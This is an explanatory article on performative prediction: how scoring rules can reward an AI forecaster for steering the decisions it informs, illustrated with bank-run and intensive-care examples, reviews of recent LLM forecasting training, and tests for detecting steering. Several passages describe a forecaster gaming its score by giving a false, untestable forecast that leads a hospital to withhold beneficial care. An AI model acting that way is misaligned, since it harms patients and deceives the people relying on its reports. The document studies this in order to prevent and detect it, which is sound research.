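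When several forecasts would be accurate, the forecaster can also expect a higher score from some than from others. In Oesterheld and colleagues' version of the bank run, forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% would each turn out to be accurate. Under the quadratic score, the forecaster expects 0.52 from reporting 60% and 0.82 from reporting either 10% or 90%, although the depositors would much prefer 10%. Reporting that a run is certain has an even higher expected score, 0.89, even though the real chance would then be 94.6%.

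With two outcomes, a designer can make the error as small as desired by choosing a score for which G′/G″ is small everywhere. If G(p) is exp(20p), for instance, the ratio is always 1/20, and the error in the 80% example shrinks from eight points to one. But the penalty for a small mistake is then about 3,000 times as large at 90% as at 50%, so training with this score would do little to teach a model the difference between a 50% chance and a 55% one. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that this penalty varies enormously under every score that guarantees a small error.

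With three or more outcomes, no score can make the error arbitrarily small. For any proper score, there is some response of the world under which the best report is wrong by an amount roughly in proportion to the forecast's influence. Oesterheld and colleagues also simulated 948 random worlds with five outcomes. Under the quadratic score, the average distance between the best report and the resulting probabilities was 0.10. (This is the square root of the summed squared errors, so it is not the error in any one probability.)

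### A separate forecast for each treatment

The hospital can ask for the chance of dying with extra care (20%) and without it (90%), then choose the better option. Both answers stay true whatever the hospital does. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* makes the same point about Covid-19. A forecast of many cases may lead a government to impose social distancing and so prevent them, but two forecasts, one with distancing and one without, can both be correct.

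This works only if the action accounts for the forecast's whole effect on the outcome. Suppose a patient's relatives see the 90% forecast and ask doctors not to attempt resuscitation. The forecast then affects survival other than through the hospital's decision about extra care, so the table needs separate rows for resuscitation. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules* proves that if researchers know only which variables can affect which others, they can be sure a correct forecast exists only if the listed actions block every path from forecast to outcome.

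A false table can score better than the correct one. If the model reports both rows honestly, the hospital provides the extra care and the model's expected quadratic score is 0.68. If it reports a 90% chance of death without extra care and 95% with it, the hospital doesn't provide the care, and the model's expected score is 0.82. The 90% forecast is accurate, and nobody can test the false 95% because no patient receives the extra care, but most of the patients die. The adviser in the power plant example has the same incentive to steer the decision under the max rule.

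### Which treatment each payment favours

Subtracting the penalty for misreporting from the honest score shows which treatment a score-maximizer would favour under each payment scheme. The table assumes the model forecasts accurately wherever the hospital scores it. In the row for shares, survival is worth 1 and death 0.

| Payment | Expected pay with extra care | Expected pay without it | Treatment favoured |
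|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary quadratic score | 0.68 | 0.82 | No extra care, because the result is more predictable |
| Quadratic score with inverse-probability weighting | 1.50 | 1.50 | Neither |
| Zero-sum score against an honest rival with the same information | 0 | 0 | Neither |
| Shares, bought at rising prices | 0.32 | 0.005 | Extra care, because more patients survive |

In the first row, the model's expected score is higher without extra care only because the outcome is then easier to predict. If the chance of dying without extra care were 75% instead of 90%, that expected score would fall to about 0.63, and the model would score better on average with extra care. In Hudson's worst case for very powerful predictors, dead people are more predictable than living ones. Whether a score favours a catastrophe depends on how predictable the alternatives are and how much the model's reports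 can influence events.

Of the two schemes that favour neither treatment, inverse-probability weighting requires the hospital to withhold extra care from some patients it expects would benefit. Zero-sum scoring avoids this, but a model gains by steering the hospital towards the treatment its rival forecasts less accurately.

*Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules* proposes another way to remove the preference, which is to charge the model only for its estimated error. The hospital gives the same treatment to n similar patients, a fraction r of whom die. If the forecast was p, the charge is

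(r − p)² − r(1 − r)/(n − 1).

The second term corrects for chance variation in r, so the average penalty is the squared error in the forecast. An accurate forecast therefore has an average penalty of zero under either treatment, however unpredictable the individual results. Because the model neither gains nor loses by steering, even a slight incentive from elsewhere in its training could determine what it reports about the treatment that patients don't get.

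Shares give the predictor the same preference between treatments as the hospital. By the theorem on recommendations, shares can't also reward accuracy about anything except the average result. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules* gives a way around this limit when the decision maker knows that no two actions are close in value. Suppose the hospital knows that one treatment's survival rate is more than 50 percentage points higher than the other's. It can pay 1 for each survivor plus half of a strictly proper score between 0 and 1. The accuracy payment is then too small to make the worse treatment attractive, but it still rewards an honest forecast of the full range of results.

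A model rewarded with shares has an incentive to bring about good results, or results the hospital will judge to be good. The incentive applies to any way the model can affect patients, not only to its choice of treatment. Its developers may have chosen a predictor because they didn't want a system with such a goal.

### Training that leaves out the model's influence

All of these results describe a forecaster that considers what each possible report would lead to and picks the one with the highest expected score. A neural network might not do this, even if developers trained it with the same score.

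The usual way to train a predictor is to take the outcome that occurred and adjust the network so that its forecast would have scored slightly better on that outcome. The calculation doesn't include the fact that a different forecast might have led to a different outcome. For two outcomes, Oesterheld and colleagues' analysis gives an average adjustment in proportion to

G″(p) × (f(p) − p),

which is zero when the forecast is accurate. The adjustment that would maximize the score has an additional term, f′(p) × G′(p), which is the reward for influencing the event. In the earlier example, training without this term settles at the accurate forecast of 80%, and training with it settles at 90%.

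In the bank-run example, training without the extra term leads to a forecast of 10% if the model's first forecast is below 60%, and 90% if it is above. Both forecasts are accurate, and the starting point, not the score, determines which one the model reaches. Oesterheld and colleagues consider such a predictor safer than a score-maximizer because it doesn't choose among accurate forecasts to achieve a goal. Training could still lead to the 90% forecast, which would be worse for the bank's depositors.

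They also describe the difference as a game between a forecaster and a second player who sets the world's probabilities in response. If both move at once, the forecaster has to take the probabilities as given, and the only equilibria are accurate forecasts. If the forecaster moves first and knows how the second player will respond, it can choose a forecast for its effect on the probabilities. Developers can use a proper score in either game, so knowing that they used one isn't enough to tell which game the model is playing.

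Training on past events removes a forecast's influence on the outcome. If a model learns from elections that are already over, no forecast can change who won, and the honest report scores best in every training example. Armstrong and O'Rorke's counterfactual oracle is designed to prevent this influence for new events by hiding the answers that count towards its score. A network that produces a probability directly, without considering alternative reports, would then have had no opportunity to learn to steer outcomes.

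But a predictor that doesn't steer can still be wrong about actions that nobody takes. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules* proves that if every action has some chance of being taken whatever the forecast, fitting conditional forecasts to data gives the correct table, and retraining leaves it unchanged. If the hospital always gives these patients extra care, its data don't show what happens without that care. Random choices provide the missing data, so they are useful even when no forecaster has a reason to lie.

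An honest mistake can also prevent its own correction. Suppose a model has seen very few patients who received extra care and wrongly predicts that patients who receive it have a 95% chance of dying. The hospital stops providing the care, so no new results contradict the prediction. The model's reports are then the same as those of a model that deliberately misreported to get a better score.

### How a predictor could learn to steer

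Hudson lists several ways a predictor could come to steer outcomes even if its developers never train it through its effect on decisions.

A model might search over reports and choose the one with the highest expected score. Developers could build in this search, or the model could learn to search because it helps with other tasks. Many language models write out their reasoning before they forecast, and that reasoning could include what readers will do with the answer. To steer readers' actions, the model would also have to aim for a high score in the new situation, and a model that can plan won't necessarily do that.

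Selection among finished models can favour steering even if no model reasons this way. Suppose a company supplies slightly different versions of a model to twenty hospitals and keeps the version with the best average score. Nineteen report honestly, their hospitals provide extra care, and they average 0.68. One mistakenly gives treated patients a 95% chance of dying. Its hospital provides no extra care, and it averages 0.82, so the company keeps it. Oesterheld and colleagues make a similar point about developers who choose training settings by comparing total scores after the forecasts have had their effect.

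The company could avoid this by comparing all the versions on the same patients. It could also measure how much better another forecast would have scored on the results of each version's own patients. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, this shortfall averages zero in the long run only if the expected penalty for inaccurate forecasts does too. A model that calls a bank run certain when the real chance is 94.6% gets a high score but also has a measurable shortfall. This measure detects inaccurate forecasts of what happened, but not a false forecast about a treatment that nobody received.

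Training on past events can't show whether a model has learned to report what it believes or to report whatever will score best, because both give the same answers about events that are already over. The answers differ when people start acting on the model's forecasts and the model can tell that they do. The training data also give no reason to expect a model that steers outcomes to improve its score. A model that only predicts fits the data just as well and may be easier for training to find, but the scoring theorems don't establish which is more likely.

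Hudson's remaining route to steering is that developers may build powerful models without gradient-based training. But some existing gradient methods can also reward steering. Oesterheld and colleagues give the example of policy gradients, a common form of reinforcement learning. These methods treat the forecast as an action, try several forecasts, and make the ones that led to high rewards more likely. If a forecast can affect the outcome it predicts, its reward includes the benefit of that influence.

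Reporting a probability amounts to choosing an action if something compares reports by the results they lead to. That could be the training method, a developer picking the best of several models, or the model's own reasoning. Without such a comparison, the report still affects what people do, but the score is no reason to expect the report to favour predictable results.

### Language models trained as forecasters

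Since 2025, several groups have used reinforcement learning with a proper score to train language models to forecast real events. Most have used questions whose answers were already known. *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025) used about 10,000 real questions and 90,000 synthetic ones, each with news articles published before the prediction date. Its best system, which combined seven training runs, had an average squared error of 0.190 on recent questions, significantly lower than that of much larger models, and made a 10% return on simulated bets. The training forecasts and simulated bets could not change the events.

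*Do Your Own Research* (Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues, 2026) trained a model that gathered its own evidence. The training used more than 2,100 settled questions from Polymarket, a prediction market, and searches were filtered so that the model saw only information published before each question's cutoff. Calibration, the match between stated probabilities and actual frequencies, improved by 30% to 40%, and the average number of searches fell from 3.8 to 2.25. On 265 test questions, the trained model's error was slightly lower than that of Claude Opus 4.5 (0.254 against 0.256), at about 5% of the cost. Training thus changed the model's actions as well as its reports, but the actions were searches, which could not affect outcomes that were already fixed.

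*FutureWorld* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) came closer to the situation in which a model could learn to steer. Each evening its system gave three small language models up to 500 questions about the next day, such as whether the highest temperature in Dallas would be 84 or 85°F. The models searched the web and gave a probability. The following evening, the system looked up the results and used the squared error to update the models. It discarded questions whose results weren't available in time, about 36% of them in one five-day period. Over eight days of training, accuracy generally improved and the errors in the probabilities fell.

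The events were still in the future, so in principle a forecast could have affected them. A forecast can't change the weather in Dallas, but it might affect some of the other events that Han and colleagues ask about in a separate daily test. They ask which words Google will use in its next earnings call, and an executive who read the forecast could decide to say one of them. They also ask about the price of pigs, which could move if enough traders acted on the model's forecast. But the training system only stored its forecasts for later scoring, so they had no obvious way to influence anyone.

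Afifi and colleagues and Han and colleagues both used GRPO, a policy-gradient method that samples several answers to the same question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. Even if somebody acts on the forecasts, Oesterheld and colleagues' warning about policy gradients may not apply to the method of Han and colleagues, who score all four sampled forecasts for a question against the same real outcome. Apart from a scaling factor, comparing each score with the group's average is Hudson's zero-sum score, with the other samples as rivals. If one forecast made the event easier to predict, it would raise the others' scores as well.

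In the intensive-care example, suppose the model samples forecasts of 70% and 72%. If the hospital applies each forecast to a different patient, the 70% forecast leads to no extra care and an expected squared error of 0.13, while the 72% forecast leads to extra care and an error of 0.43. Training then reinforces the forecast that withholds care. If the hospital instead acts on the 70% forecast for a single patient and scores both forecasts on that patient, the expected errors are 0.130 for the 70% forecast and 0.122 for the 72% forecast. Training then reinforces the 72% forecast, because it is closer to the true probability without extra care, 90%.

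The protection is incomplete for the same reasons as in other zero-sum contests. One sample may contain information the others lack, and a forecast about a treatment the patient doesn't receive is still untested. The protection also disappears if developers later select among models by their raw scores. But because of it, live training on a proper score doesn't automatically reward steering, even with a policy gradient.

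In their survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, Xu, Tang and colleagues (2026) warn that in markets, published forecasts can influence the outcomes they predict. They find that existing evaluations haven't established such effects, partly because some use historical simulations. The work on trained forecasters shows that proper scores can improve predictions of events the models don't influence, but it provides almost no evidence about what the same models would do if their forecasts selected actions.

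### What developers would have to measure

Othman and Sandholm's theorem shows that, under the max rule, a symmetric score will sometimes favour a false report, whether or not any model exploits this. To show that a model does exploit it, developers would need to observe its reports changing with the opportunity to gain from misreporting. Hudson's small networks learned to steer, but their training directly rewarded steering, so they don't show how often it emerges without such a reward.

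Language models make plenty of mistakes for reasons other than steering, so inaccurate forecasts alone don't show that a model is steering. Xu and colleagues report that leading models overstate probabilities on prediction-market questions, and that models which reason for longer can be more overconfident. A single outcome can also reward a lucky guess, so some of what a model learns from its scores may be noise.

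Developers could tell steering from ignorance by comparing two types of patient with the same number of past cases. For both types, 20% die with extra care. Without it, 90% of the first type die and 75% of the second. A model that lacks data about extra care should make similar mistakes about both types. A model that steers to raise its quadratic score should exaggerate the danger of extra care only for the first type, since withholding extra care from the second would lower its score. The developers could check the forecasts on simulated patients whose true chances of dying they know, so that no real patient is denied extra care.

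They could also give the model the same evidence but different instructions about how people will use its forecasts. One version would say that the hospital follows the max rule, and another that it seals the forecasts until the treatment is over. An honest table of conditional forecasts should be the same in both. If the forecast for extra care becomes more pessimistic only when the hospital will act on it, and only where that change would raise the score, lack of data is an unlikely explanation.

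A third source of evidence is the network's internal activity. Xu and colleagues describe research in which simple statistical readouts of this activity gave better-calibrated probabilities than the models' stated forecasts. Many forecasts were largely determined before the model began to write out its reasoning, so the written reasoning may not show how a model arrived at its report. A gap between the internal estimate and the stated one would justify looking further, but it could come from ordinary overconfidence unless it grew when the model could gain by steering the decision.

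A model that passed these tests could still change with further training. Researchers have so far trained forecasters on outcomes that the forecasts could not practically affect. If a company starts acting on a model's forecasts and then uses the results to retrain it or choose its successor, the scores will include the effects of those forecasts, and the company would have to repeat the tests.
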